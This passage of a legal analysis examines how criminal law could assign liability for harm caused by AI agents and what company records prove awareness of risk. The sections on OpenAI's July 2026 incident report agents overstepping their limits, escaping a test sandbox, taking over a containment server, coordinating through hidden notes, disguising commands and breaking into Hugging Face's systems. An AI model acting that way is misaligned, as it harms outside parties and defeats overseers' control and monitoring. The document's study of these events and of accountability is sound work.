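The diagram is a useful way to organise evidence, but its ratings suit civil courts better than criminal ones. A heavy arrow combines how much someone contributed to the harm with how blameworthy they were. A civil court can use that combination to divide the damages, but a criminal court must consider the two separately, because the prosecutor has to prove both causation and the guilty mind beyond reasonable doubt. Mukherjee and Chang would also treat a developer as knowing about any risk its system had logged. That may be fair in a claim for damages, but a log entry nobody read does not prove conscious disregard. None of Mukherjee and Chang's five detailed case studies is a prosecution.

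*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) focuses on the moment when an agent departs from what its user authorised. In one example, a man asked an agent to find him a chance to speak at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs for a corporate sponsorship. He had authorised the search for a speaking slot but not the payment, and a record of the conversation would show where the agent went beyond what he had authorised.

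Finding that moment helps to clear users, but it helps the company that released the agent much less. The hospital agent also departed from its instructions when it overrode the hold, but the executive had approved its release knowing that it sometimes did so.

Krook analyses five scenarios, each with a user, a developer, an AI agent and a hired human, which makes 20 possible findings of guilt. One of the 20 is a clear case of liability, ten depend on what the person knew or intended, and nine are findings of no liability. Krook presents this as evidence of a serious gap in the law, but the gap is narrower and consists mainly of crimes that no human ordered and no developer had reason to expect. Five of the nine findings of no liability concern the AI agent, which cannot be guilty under present law and would gain nothing by escaping punishment. It is also normal for guilt to depend on what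 people knew.

### California's ban on blaming the AI

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. As Yao explains, the law rules out autonomy only as a standalone defence. A defendant can still dispute causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable, or say that somebody else was at fault.

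AB 316 concerns civil claims. It is part of California's Civil Code and covers harm to a "plaintiff", the person who sues. It would not apply if a California prosecutor charged the hospital executive with manslaughter.

A similar law for criminal trials would probably change little. Autonomy has never been a separate defence to manslaughter, and a defendant who points to it is denying causation or awareness of the risk. Prosecutors have to prove both, and a law that stopped defendants from contesting either would raise serious constitutional problems.

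### Uber's test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. It was the first time a self-driving car had killed a pedestrian. The car was driving itself, with an Uber employee, Rafaela Vasquez, behind the wheel to take over if necessary.

Federal accident investigators found that the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the crash. The software classified her first as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then as a bicycle, and switched between categories several times. With each switch it discarded the record of her movement, so it could not predict her path. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians away from a crossing.

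With 1.2 seconds left, the software determined that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before reacting to an emergency, to avoid braking for false alarms. Uber had also set the car's factory-fitted emergency braking to stay off while Uber's system was driving. The car hit Herzberg at about 39 miles an hour.

Five days earlier, Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's self-driving unit, had emailed executives and company lawyers. According to a story The Information published that December, he warned that the cars were routinely in accidents, that a car had been damaged almost every other day in February, and that some of the human operators seemed poorly vetted or trained. Uber had recently reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one.

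In a March 2019 letter, Sheila Polk, the prosecutor handling the case, wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation" but did not explain why. Mukherjee and Chang interpret the decision as effectively treating the car's software as incapable of criminal intent. No software is capable of criminal intent, and this has no bearing on whether Uber's managers were reckless. Polk may have thought that Miller's email was too general, that no single manager knew enough, or that Vasquez's inattention was the real cause.

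Vasquez's inattention is a poor reason to clear Uber. Her phone had been streaming a television talent show, and she was looking down for much of the last few seconds before the crash. But Uber had put her in the car as a safeguard because it expected its software to make mistakes, and people who watch a machine that usually works tend to stop paying attention. Her lapse was no more surprising than the hospital nurses' missing an order. The investigators named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash, but they also blamed Uber for supervising its operators poorly.

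A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. Her lawyers said that she had only been listening to the show and had looked down at a work device. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years' supervised probation. Endangerment in Arizona requires recklessness but not a death, so the plea meant prosecutors did not have to prove that she, rather than Uber's software, had caused Herzberg's death.

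### Tesla's drivers and Cruise's report

In December 2019, a Tesla Model S left a freeway in Gardena, California, ran a red light at 74 miles an hour and hit another car, killing Gilberto Lopez and Maria Guadalupe Nieves-Lopez. The Tesla's driver, Kevin Aziz Riad, was using Autopilot, which steers and controls speed but requires the driver to stay alert. Data from the car showed he had not braked in the six minutes before the crash.

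Los Angeles prosecutors charged Riad with two counts of vehicular manslaughter, apparently the first felony case in America against a driver using a widely sold system of this kind. They did not charge Tesla, and the charging documents did not mention Autopilot. Riad pleaded no contest, which leads to a conviction without an admission of guilt, and received probation in 2023.

A civil jury divided the responsibility for a similar crash differently. In August 2025 it found a driver using Autopilot two-thirds responsible, and Tesla one-third responsible, for the death of Naibel Benavides, whom the driver hit in Florida in 2019. A criminal jury cannot divide guilt into shares, but it can convict both a driver and a company of manslaughter for the same death if each was reckless, because neither has to be the only cause.

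In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her too and stopped. According to Mukherjee and Chang, its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the taxi began to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. The human driver's act did not meaningfully cause the dragging, and nobody in the taxi could share the blame.

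Cruise was criminally charged over a report it later submitted to federal regulators, which left out the dragging. It admitted this and in November 2024 agreed to pay a $500,000 fine under a deferred prosecution agreement. As with the British offences of withholding safety information, prosecutors did not have to prove what any engineer had foreseen.

### Florida's investigation of OpenAI

The driving systems that Uber, Tesla and Cruise put on the road controlled the cars directly. When a chatbot answers a user's questions about guns, the user still has to decide to kill someone and fire the gun. That makes causation much harder to prove against the chatbot's maker, and Florida has chosen a theory of guilt that largely avoids the problem.

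On 17 April 2025 a gunman killed two people and injured six others at Florida State University. A year later the state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI. The Next Web's *Florida launches criminal investigation into OpenAI over ChatGPT’s alleged role* described it as the first criminal investigation in the United States into an AI company over a mass shooting. According to WYSU's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting* (2026), Uthmeier said the accused, Phoenix Ikner, had asked ChatGPT which gun and ammunition to use and when the campus would be busiest. Lawyers have put more than 200 of his AI messages into evidence in his own case.

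Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier's theory is that OpenAI may have aided the crime. *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026) explains that anyone who aids, abets or counsels a crime in Florida is as responsible for it as the person who commits it. The office demanded OpenAI's policies and training materials on threats of harm and on reporting crimes to the police, as well as charts showing who its senior managers were on three dates. Uthmeier was unsure whether OpenAI was criminally liable, but said he wanted to find out "who knew what, designed what, or should have done what".

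OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had given factual answers widely available on the internet and "did not encourage or promote illegal or harmful activity". The company said it had contacted the police about the suspect's account after the shooting and was still cooperating.

The first part of that reply is a strong argument against factual causation, because a gunman who could have found the same facts with a search engine might have killed the same people. It is weaker against a charge of aiding a crime, because prosecutors need not prove that the crime would have failed without the help. English law is similar. Krook cites *R v Giannetto* (1997), in which the judges accepted that replying "oh goody" to a man who says he is going to kill his wife could be enough encouragement.

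But Florida requires an accomplice to have a conscious intent that the crime take place, and nothing made public suggests that anyone at OpenAI wanted a shooting. Uthmeier has said that prosecutors would bring a murder charge against a person who had given ChatGPT's answers. That comparison has the same flaw as Paul Ohm's remark about replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee", because the imagined person has read and understood the messages. As far as anyone has reported, no employee read Ikner's messages before the shooting.

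Florida could instead charge manslaughter by culpable negligence, which requires reckless disregard for human life but no wish for anyone to die. Prosecutors would have to prove causation, and the gunman's decision to kill would be the obvious intervening act. The Crumbley case would be their best answer to that objection, but they would need evidence that OpenAI had a specific warning about this user.

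OpenAI had a warning of that kind before another shooting. In February 2026 an attacker killed eight people in British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the alleged attacker's account months earlier, but the person had opened another. WYSU cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI's systems had flagged the first account's posts and staff had considered calling the police, but the company decided against it. A prosecutor could compare those employees with the Crumbleys, who also saw a warning sign and left a young person free to act. The comparison is imperfect because parents have a legal duty to control a child, while a company generally has no duty to report a customer to the police.

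Florida's other main case is a civil suit, which it filed on 1 June 2026 against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO* quotes the complaint's allegation that they acted "despite knowing the danger of ChatGPT". According to Engadget's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over alleged 'exploitation of users'* (2026), Uthmeier accused Altman of "utter disregard for the risk to human life". His phrase is nearly the language of depraved indifference, but the suit seeks penalties and court orders, and the state does not have to prove its claims beyond reasonable doubt.

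Since then Florida has pressed the civil case harder than the criminal one. The criminal investigation was still open on 8 September, when Uthmeier also called for new laws (Rohrer, 2026, *Uthmeier seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes in Florida*). On 28 September he asked the judge in the civil case to halt the development of new OpenAI models until the company added safety measures (Kveglis, 2026, *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development*). Several other states sued in October. They also accuse OpenAI of failing to control systems capable of cyberattacks (International Business Times, 2026, *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits From Multiple States Over Claims ChatGPT Harms Children*), an issue since its agents' break-in that July. By early December, it appears that OpenAI had not been criminally charged and Florida had not decided to close its investigation.

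People injured in the university shooting have also sued. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss one woman's claim, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone. A ruling on that request would not bind a criminal court, but it could be an early sign of how foreseeable judges think such crimes are.

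### Whom prosecutors have charged

| Case | What the system did | What a person did | Who faced charges | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, 2018 | Drove the car | Safety driver looked away | Safety driver | Guilty plea to endangerment |
| Tesla, 2019 | Steered and controlled speed | Driver did not brake | Driver | No-contest plea to vehicular manslaughter |
| Cruise, 2023 | Dragged a pedestrian | Another driver hit her first | Cruise, over its report | Fine and deferred prosecution |
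| Florida State University, 2025 | Answered questions | Gunman shot eight people | Accused gunman | No known charge against OpenAI |

In both fatal car crashes, prosecutors charged the person behind the wheel but not the company. They have also charged chatbot users. In December 2021 Jaswant Singh Chail climbed into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He had told a chatbot on the app Replika that he was an assassin, and Krook quotes its reply, "I'm impressed." He received nine years in prison, and the company behind Replika faced no charge. In Florida, a former financial analyst used ChatGPT to plan the murder of his ex-girlfriend, and OpenAI reported him to the FBI. CNN Chile's *Estados Unidos* reports that he accepted a plea deal on charges that included threatening to kill or injure someone.

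The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame when a system they had little control over fails, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers. The term fits Vasquez better than it fits Riad, who chose to use Autopilot on a public road, and it does not fit Chail at all.

Prosecutors also have ordinary reasons to charge the nearest person. Traffic law gives drivers a clear duty to watch the road, and a video of someone looking down is easier to explain to a jury than the design of a braking system. Prosecutors who charge the driver also don't have to search a company for an employee who knew enough to be charged.

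These cases do not establish that companies cannot be liable for manslaughter. Vasquez and Riad both made plea deals, so no jury weighed their lapses against the design of the software, and no appeal court ruled on whether a system's own choice breaks the chain of causation. Polk's decision binds no other prosecutor. The Uber and Tesla cars each had a human at the wheel, unlike a driverless taxi. There are too few cases to show how often prosecutors consider charging a company and quietly decide against it, or what they would do with a memo that predicted a death.

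In the hospital example, a prosecutor who followed the pattern of the car cases would start with the nearest person, the nurse who missed the unsafe order. But the nurse had never seen the memo and may not have known that the agent could override a hold. Without that awareness, the nurse could not be guilty of reckless manslaughter, and one missed check is a weak basis for negligent homicide. The prosecutor would have to look further back, to the people who had predicted that nurses would miss half of these orders.

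## What deployment records would prove awareness of risk

A prosecutor who pursues the people behind the release instead of the nurse has to prove what those people knew, and most of that proof will come from the company's own files. A deployment record is any document or log that people or software produce while a company tests, approves, runs or monitors an AI system. It proves awareness only if it reached the defendant before the decision that caused the harm and describes the danger that later hurt someone. A precise test report doesn't prove awareness if nobody opened it, and neither does an essay on the dangers of AI in general, even if everyone at the company has read it.

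### Test results, thresholds and approvals

Pre-release test results are the best evidence of how large a risk was, because testers counted the failures, but they are much weaker evidence of who knew about it. Testers often leave results on a shared dashboard that an executive could have opened but perhaps never did. Alone, such results support a charge of negligence at most, on the ground that a careful executive would have asked for them. An email attachment, a meeting slide or a log of who opened the file can turn the same results into evidence of recklessness.

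Developers publish a system card with a new model, describing the tests they ran, the failures they found and the safeguards they added. Some also publish risk reports on dangers they see across all their models. Senior staff usually review these documents, so a developer can hardly deny knowing what they contain. A hospital company that bought the model may never have opened the card, unless its contract required it to confirm that it had. Most cards are also too general to describe a risk to patients. A warning that a model sometimes exceeds its instructions gives a deployer a reason to test it on drug orders, so ignoring the warning looks more like negligence than recklessness.

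Several developers have safety frameworks, written policies that require particular safeguards once a model reaches a capability threshold, such as being able to give real help to someone making a biological weapon. A release that breaks the policy is good evidence of a gross deviation, since the company chose the standard itself. Compliance is weaker evidence of care, because a company can write its thresholds so vaguely that no model ever crosses one. A late change to the policy may be the most revealing record. Managers who relax a threshold just as a model is about to cross it, without new evidence that the old one was too strict, resemble the German robbers who put the leather strap aside as too dangerous and then used it.

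A launch approval records who made a decision and when. In many companies, a manager signs a "risk acceptance" form for the danger that remains after all precautions. In engineering, the phrase means only that the signer considers the remaining risk tolerable, and a person can think that and still trust that nobody will die. A German or Italian prosecutor might nevertheless present the form as a confession of dolus eventualis. The reasons on the form matter more than its title. A manager who writes that a second check makes an accident very unlikely is expressing trust, but if the reason given is that the launch date cannot move, the manager has put a goal ahead of the people at risk.

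### Warnings, alerts and logs

Staff warnings are the records most likely to prove recklessness, because a message has a sender, recipients and a time. They vary greatly in detail. The email that an Uber manager sent five days before the Tempe crash warned of frequent accidents and poorly trained operators, but did not identify the software fault that killed Elaine Herzberg. Replies can be even more useful, since they are often the only written record of a decision-maker's attitude.

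Incident reports are most useful for proving awareness of risk when similar harm happens again. An executive who reads about one wrongly released order and changes nothing is probably reckless about the next one. After several such reports, a court could start to infer that the executive accepted the outcome or, in an American murder case, was indifferent to it.

Monitoring software can raise far more alerts than anyone can review. An unopened alert is evidence of poor monitoring, which is a form of negligence. If an engineer closes the alert with a comment, the comment proves that the engineer knew about the event. However, on-call engineers are usually too junior for their knowledge to count as the company's under the stricter rules of attribution.

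Agent logs list what an agent did. Reasoning traces, which developers often call chain of thought, are the text a model generates while it works through a task. Both are excellent evidence of causation, but they are poor evidence of awareness because no human reads most of them. If the hospital agent generated the words "this may harm the patient" before overriding a hold, a jury could infer nothing from them about the executive's awareness unless a reviewer had seen similar traces and reported them. Some traces may not even be readable. According to Liu, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, told senators in September that researchers had found reasoning in one OpenAI model that was partly not in English and that people could not fully understand.

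A change that a company makes after a near miss proves that somebody understood the danger. The change can also support the defence, because a person who repairs a fault may sincerely trust the repair.

| Record | Who can be shown to have read it | Risk it describes | What it tends to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-release test results | Testers, and anyone who received or opened them | A measured and usually specific one | Negligence if unread, recklessness if read |
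| System card or risk report | The developer's reviewers, and deployers who confirmed reading it | Usually a general one | Negligence |
| Safety-framework threshold | Those who wrote and applied the policy | A named type of harm | Gross deviation, and recklessness if someone knowingly broke it |
| Launch approval | The person who signed it | Whatever the attached papers describe | Recklessness, or acceptance if the reasons put a goal ahead of lives |
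| Staff warning | Recipients, above all those who replied | Anything from vague unease to an exact forecast | Recklessness, or acceptance if the reply is damning |
| Incident report | Investigators and the managers they told | Harm that has already happened once | Recklessness about a repeat, or acceptance after several |
| Monitoring alert | The person who closed it | A single event | Negligence if nobody looked, recklessness in someone who did |
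| Agent log or reasoning trace | Often nobody | The agent's conduct, in detail | Causation, and awareness only if somebody read it |
| Change after a near miss | Whoever ordered it | The near miss | Awareness, but also trust in the repair |

### The file in the hospital example

The prosecutor in the hospital case would start with the email containing the engineer's memo, the server log showing when the executive opened it, and the later approval. Those records establish awareness. The testers' notes on the four failures would help show that the agent made the same kind of mistake in month five. The prosecutor would also want the research behind the claim that nurses miss half of unsafe orders, the agent's log of the fatal order, and any count of deaths under the manual process that existed when the executive signed.

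A record of a near miss would strengthen the evidence that the executive was aware of the risk. The company expected nurses to catch one unsafe order a year, and at that rate there was about a one in three chance that they had caught one in the first five months. But the nurse would have reported it to the hospital, and the executive would have known only if the hospital told the company and someone there passed the report up.

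The most valuable item could be a one-line reply to the memo, such as "Four failures could be a fluke." The statistical point is fair, but it raises the question of why the executive did not order more tests. Another 40,000 tests with the same failure rate would have narrowed the plausible range from 1 to 10 failures per 10,000 orders to about 2.5 to 6.

If the executive wrote, "The nurses will catch it," a German court would have some evidence that the executive trusted no harm would occur, although the memo contradicted that reply. The reply would help the executive much less under the Model Penal Code, because someone who trusts in luck can still consciously disregard a risk. If the executive wrote, "We can't lose two months, we'll deal with it if it happens," a prosecutor in Germany or Italy would have the best available evidence that the executive had accepted a death for the sake of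 an early launch.

The defence needs a complete file too. An executive may have asked the hospitals for extra checks in a message that the prosecutor has never seen. If the company has since dismissed the executive and is negotiating its own settlement, it may have little interest in finding that message.

### What people at OpenAI knew before the break-in

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face left an unusually full public record of what an AI company knew about its agents. The incident shows how knowledge of a danger can spread through a company without reaching the people who need it. Because no one died, it cannot illustrate recklessness towards a death, extreme indifference to life or the acceptance of a killing.

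OpenAI's technical report of 26 August traces the problem to May. Agents in training had begun leaving notes for each other on a server that was meant only to supply them with software. By 26 May some had used the server to reach the internet, and around then an internal team noticed an agent using the notes and some forbidden internet access. On 26 June agents in a hacking test took control of the server. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Responders traced the activity to the test and saw that agents were using the server as an improvised message board, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop.

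The agents' activity crashed the server on 4 July. Responders then discovered the takeover, took the server offline and blocked the weaknesses they had found. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July. The next day agents found another way onto the internet, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems.

The advice of 27 June proves that particular employees knew agents were escaping the limits of a test. It is less clear which danger they had in mind, since misusing an internal server is very different from attacking another company. The decision to resume on 7 July looks worse, because by then responders knew that agents had taken over a server meant to help contain them. But OpenAI had just made repairs, which is evidence that its staff trusted the new arrangements. According to the report, the leaders of the incident response also did not yet appreciate that the message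 board existed or why it mattered. If so, the people who had seen the board in June and the people in charge in July each knew only some of the facts. A court that followed the Massachusetts nursing home decision would not combine what they knew to find the company reckless.

On 3 August, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 colleagues from other states wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Relying on press reports, they alleged that an agent had earlier left notes on how agents could free themselves from OpenAI's controls, and that monitoring systems had been disconnected in earlier tests. A prosecutor would want to know who or what had disconnected them. The case against an employee who switched off monitoring to save time, knowing what the agents had been doing, would be much stronger than the case against anyone in OpenAI's own account.

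### What they knew during and after it

Nothing made public suggests that anyone at OpenAI knew about the attack while it was happening. By OpenAI's account, an alert on 19 July led it to investigate, and it found the link to Hugging Face on 20 July, a week after the attack ended. Hugging Face had already announced a break-in on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer worried about its own data, which would be odd if its staff had known who the attacker was. The public broadcaster KQED noted that the models "were told to hack" but not to break into another company's servers. These facts are a strong defence to any offence that requires knowledge of the intrusion.

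They are a weaker defence to recklessness, which depends on what people knew when they let the tests continue. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, and the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that in the preceding weeks OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped. The difference is crucial in criminal law, because someone who ignores a sign has seen it and may be reckless, while someone who misses it is at most negligent. California's claims are for unfair competition and public nuisance, so it does not have to choose between the two. A criminal prosecutor would, and would usually have to identify the person who saw the sign.

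The complaint also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and continued testing despite evidence that its safeguards were inadequate. Proving this would help establish a gross deviation. For now, the allegations are "based on information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for claims they expect to support later.

The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that it had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem, and that the suit seemed to single it out over a challenge every major AI lab had identified. The comparison with other labs is a reasonable answer to the charge of gross deviation. But it would be awkward for OpenAI if there is a second incident, because a company that has described a danger as well known to the industry can't later say it was unaware of it.

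Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarized the technical report as describing signs that OpenAI had missed and failed to act on. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to an earlier response, "with the benefit of hindsight". After the attack, it searched the reasoning traces and outputs from millions of past runs and found that cheating had increased during the training of the models involved. OpenAI had held that evidence for some time, but nobody had read it in this way. Unread traces are evidence that OpenAI could have known of the risk, which supports a finding of negligence but not recklessness.

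OpenAI also found that running agents with the instructions and software its customers use could cut the rate of attacks on systems outside their task more than a hundredfold. A prosecutor might compare this with the hospital sign-off, which removed 90% of the risk. However, OpenAI measured the effect only afterwards, and it had removed safeguards from the tests to find out what the models could do. A properly sealed test environment is the more important precaution.

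The outside investigation is of limited use in proving awareness of risk. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on the same day as OpenAI's report. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and studied about 1,300 transcripts. Their scope covered the agents' behaviour but not OpenAI's response to the incident. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gave the period they examined as 7 to 13 July. METR explains that the agreed period began on 26 June, but that nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. The researchers therefore had little to say about the decision to let the June test continue, which is the decision a prosecutor would most want to understand.

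According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has since called for deeper investigations to establish which safeguards were active, whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour, and whether the developer's planned repairs would address the causes. In a later trial, answers to the last question would show whether a company had good reason to trust its repairs.

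Other legal actions may produce more documents. The Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced a subpoena to OpenAI on 24 August. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a nonprofit, sued OpenAI in September under California's computer-access law. Liu reports that the group wants a court order to keep OpenAI and its agents out of other people's systems, and that OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". California complains that OpenAI has answered the state's subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders.

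### A second incident

People at OpenAI know much more about the risk now than they did in July. According to the California Attorney General, the company has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. An employee who approves another hacking test with weak containment would therefore struggle to deny being aware that the agents might attack an outsider.

The same is increasingly true at other companies. Four nonprofits filed Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) on 12 November against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX. The complaint lists several later incidents, including unauthorised access to an Australian government healthcare database and a false report to the Philadelphia police. It alleges that both happened without human direction.

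If escaped agents now disabled a hospital's computers and a patient died, the defence could argue that nobody had foreseen a death, because OpenAI knew about break-ins from the July attack but the victims of that attack lost only data and time. The Australian incident weakens that argument because it involved a health system, although reading a health database does not endanger patients the way shutting down a ward's equipment would. The prosecutor would have a stronger case if OpenAI had been warned that agents had damaged or nearly damaged something on which lives depended.

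The defence would also say that a newer model caused the harm, as Ford did about its older Pintos, and would point to the precautions OpenAI announced in August, including stricter network isolation, closer monitoring of reasoning traces and a tool for halting tests quickly. If those precautions were working and agents escaped anyway, they would be good evidence that OpenAI's staff had trusted them. If managers had postponed them to meet a deadline, the August report would be evidence that the company had considered them necessary.

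A record of general fear among employees is weaker evidence. On 24 November, the Axios article *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* reported that many people at both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies reportedly had internal models that were far more powerful than their public ones and had been hard to contain or control in tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, and others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

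These replies make it hard for either company's leaders to claim they had not heard about the fears. But the reported fears don't identify who might be hurt or how, so on their own they would prove little about a particular death. A signed message from one of those employees to an executive, with the test results attached, would help a prosecutor more than the whole article. The replies also help the defence, since a company that actually holds a model back is taking a precaution.

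### Laws that require companies to keep records

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model. If they use models internally, they must assess the catastrophic risk from that use and send summaries of the assessments to the state. A developer that removes trade secrets or other sensitive details from a published document must keep the full version for five years. The attorney general can seek civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

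SB 53 requires a developer to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, but a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. The July break-in injured nobody, so it would not qualify on that ground. A separate category covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could argue about whether the agents' attempts to disguise their work qualified. The law also protects certain employees who report serious dangers, which should make staff warnings more common.

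New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, requires companies to report a safety incident within 72 hours, so a company will usually write its first account before it has settled on an explanation. Prosecutors tend to find such accounts more revealing than polished ones.

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically. Providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, and providers must report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within ten days if someone has died. The logging rules were due to apply in August 2026, but that spring EU legislators agreed to postpone them until December 2027 for most stand-alone systems and August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models already have to document and report serious incidents. Six months is short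 for a criminal investigation. If a patient died in month five and the police arrived in month twelve, the company could lawfully have deleted the log of the fatal order, unless another rule required the company to keep it.

The AI Kill Switch Act is still a bill. If Congress passed it, no executive could plausibly claim to have missed the warning in a government order to shut down a model.

For the hospital company, older medical device rules might matter more than any of these laws. If its agent counts as a device in the United States, the manufacturer must tell the Food and Drug Administration within 30 days of learning that the agent may have contributed to a death. The same deadline applies to a malfunction that would probably cause death or serious injury if it happened again. So if a nurse reported a near miss to the company in month three, the agency could have a dated record of it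 before anybody died.

### Privilege, admissibility and deletion

A company can refuse to hand over confidential communications with its lawyers that were made to get legal advice. American law also gives some protection to documents that people prepare because they expect a lawsuit. After the July break-in, OpenAI brought in outside lawyers, whose experts included the security firm CrowdStrike. Companies commonly bring in experts through their lawyers, which lets them claim protection for the experts' findings.

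Privilege covers communications with lawyers but not the underlying facts, as the Supreme Court held in *Upjohn v. United States* (1981). An engineer who told a lawyer about the message board can still be asked in court whether she saw it. Copying an ordinary business document to a lawyer does not make it privileged either. In 2020 a federal court ordered Capital One to hand over a security firm's report on a data breach, although lawyers had commissioned it, because the bank would have needed much the same report anyway. The hospital memo is an even clearer case because the engineer wrote it to inform a release decision, months before anyone was thinking about a lawsuit.

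Privilege also does not protect a client who uses a lawyer's help to commit or conceal a crime. A company has no right against self-incrimination in American law, so it cannot refuse a valid demand for its records on the ground that they would help convict it.

The next obstacle is the rule against hearsay, which generally stops a party from using an out-of-court statement to prove that the statement is true. The prosecutor can avoid the rule by using the memo only to prove what the executive had read. To prove that the agent was expected to kill one patient a year, the prosecutor would probably call the engineer and the testers as witnesses. American courts usually don't treat purely automatic logs as hearsay, since no person made the statement, but somebody still has to show that the logs are reliable.

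Awareness of risk is harder to prove when agents tamper with their own records. METR found that agents had disguised some of their commands in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale. OpenAI wrote that none of the tampering attempts it had observed affected the logs that ultimately reach its graders or monitors. The two findings may concern different copies of the records. A defence lawyer would still use METR's finding to challenge a transcript. METR's own analysis relied heavily on AI agents that it described as often unreliable.

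Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which most states have copied in some form, a party cannot prove fault with evidence of a precaution taken after the harm. If the hospital company switches on the sign-off after the patient's death, the prosecutor cannot present that as an admission that the executive should have done so earlier. The rule is meant to avoid discouraging such precautions. It would not protect an executive who refused to switch on the sign-off after the first death and faced trial over a second.

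Companies may delete old records under an ordinary schedule, but not to keep them from investigators. A federal law passed after the Enron scandal carries up to 20 years in prison for destroying records with intent to obstruct a federal investigation, even one that has not started. The attorneys general therefore gave OpenAI formal notice in their August letter to preserve 11 classes of material, including anything about employees' concerns over safeguards, and warned of penalties for losing it. They also demanded that OpenAI not retaliate against whistleblowers.

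Companies often get into trouble by leaving automatic deletion on. In 2023 a federal judge found that Google had failed to preserve employees' chats because it left on a setting that deleted them after 24 hours, and he allowed the jury in Epic Games' civil lawsuit to draw conclusions from the loss. In a criminal trial, if an executive had deleted the memo after the patient died, the prosecutor could use the deletion as evidence of a guilty conscience and also charge it as a second offence.

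### Whether liability punishes those who look for risks

Nearly all the records in the hospital file exist because someone at the company was careful. A company that never tested its agent would have no memo and no count of failures, so a prosecutor would find it harder to prove that anyone there was reckless. The most serious objection to relying on such records is that it puts companies at greater legal risk for looking for dangers, which society needs them to do.

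W. Kip Viscusi tested part of the objection in *Corporate Risk Analysis: A Reckless Act?* (2000). He gave nearly 500 people eligible for jury service written accounts of a car company that had decided against a safety improvement, and asked them about punitive damages. In some versions, the company had first compared the cost of the improvement with the value of the lives it would save. The mock jurors tended to punish the company more heavily when it had done this analysis. Placing a higher value on each life didn't reduce the awards and seems to have increased them, probably because jurors used the company's figure as a starting point.

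The participants were not deciding guilt. Like those in the later study of the Model Penal Code's mental states, they read short summaries and did not discuss them. They may also have been reacting more to the price put on a life than to the search for danger. The hospital memo includes a count of deaths but puts no price on them. If the engineer had added the revenue the company would lose by waiting two months, the executive would have been better informed, but the memo would have looked far worse to a jury. Judges may be less susceptible. Viscusi's 2001 comparison found that nearly 100 judges were generally less prone to such errors than jurors, which is some reassurance in countries where professional judges decide guilt or help to decide it.

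In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan applies the objection directly to AI developers. Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the main basis for civil claims against them, but expects the threat of such claims to discourage companies from investigating and disclosing new risks. That is especially worrying because society depends heavily on them to discover those risks. Ramakrishnan does not think courts or legislatures can solve the problem by adjusting liability rules.

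The problem should be worse in the law of recklessness, where ignorance is a defence, than in negligence, where a court can consider what a careful developer would have discovered. But prosecutions are rare, and lawsuits are a more immediate worry for most companies.

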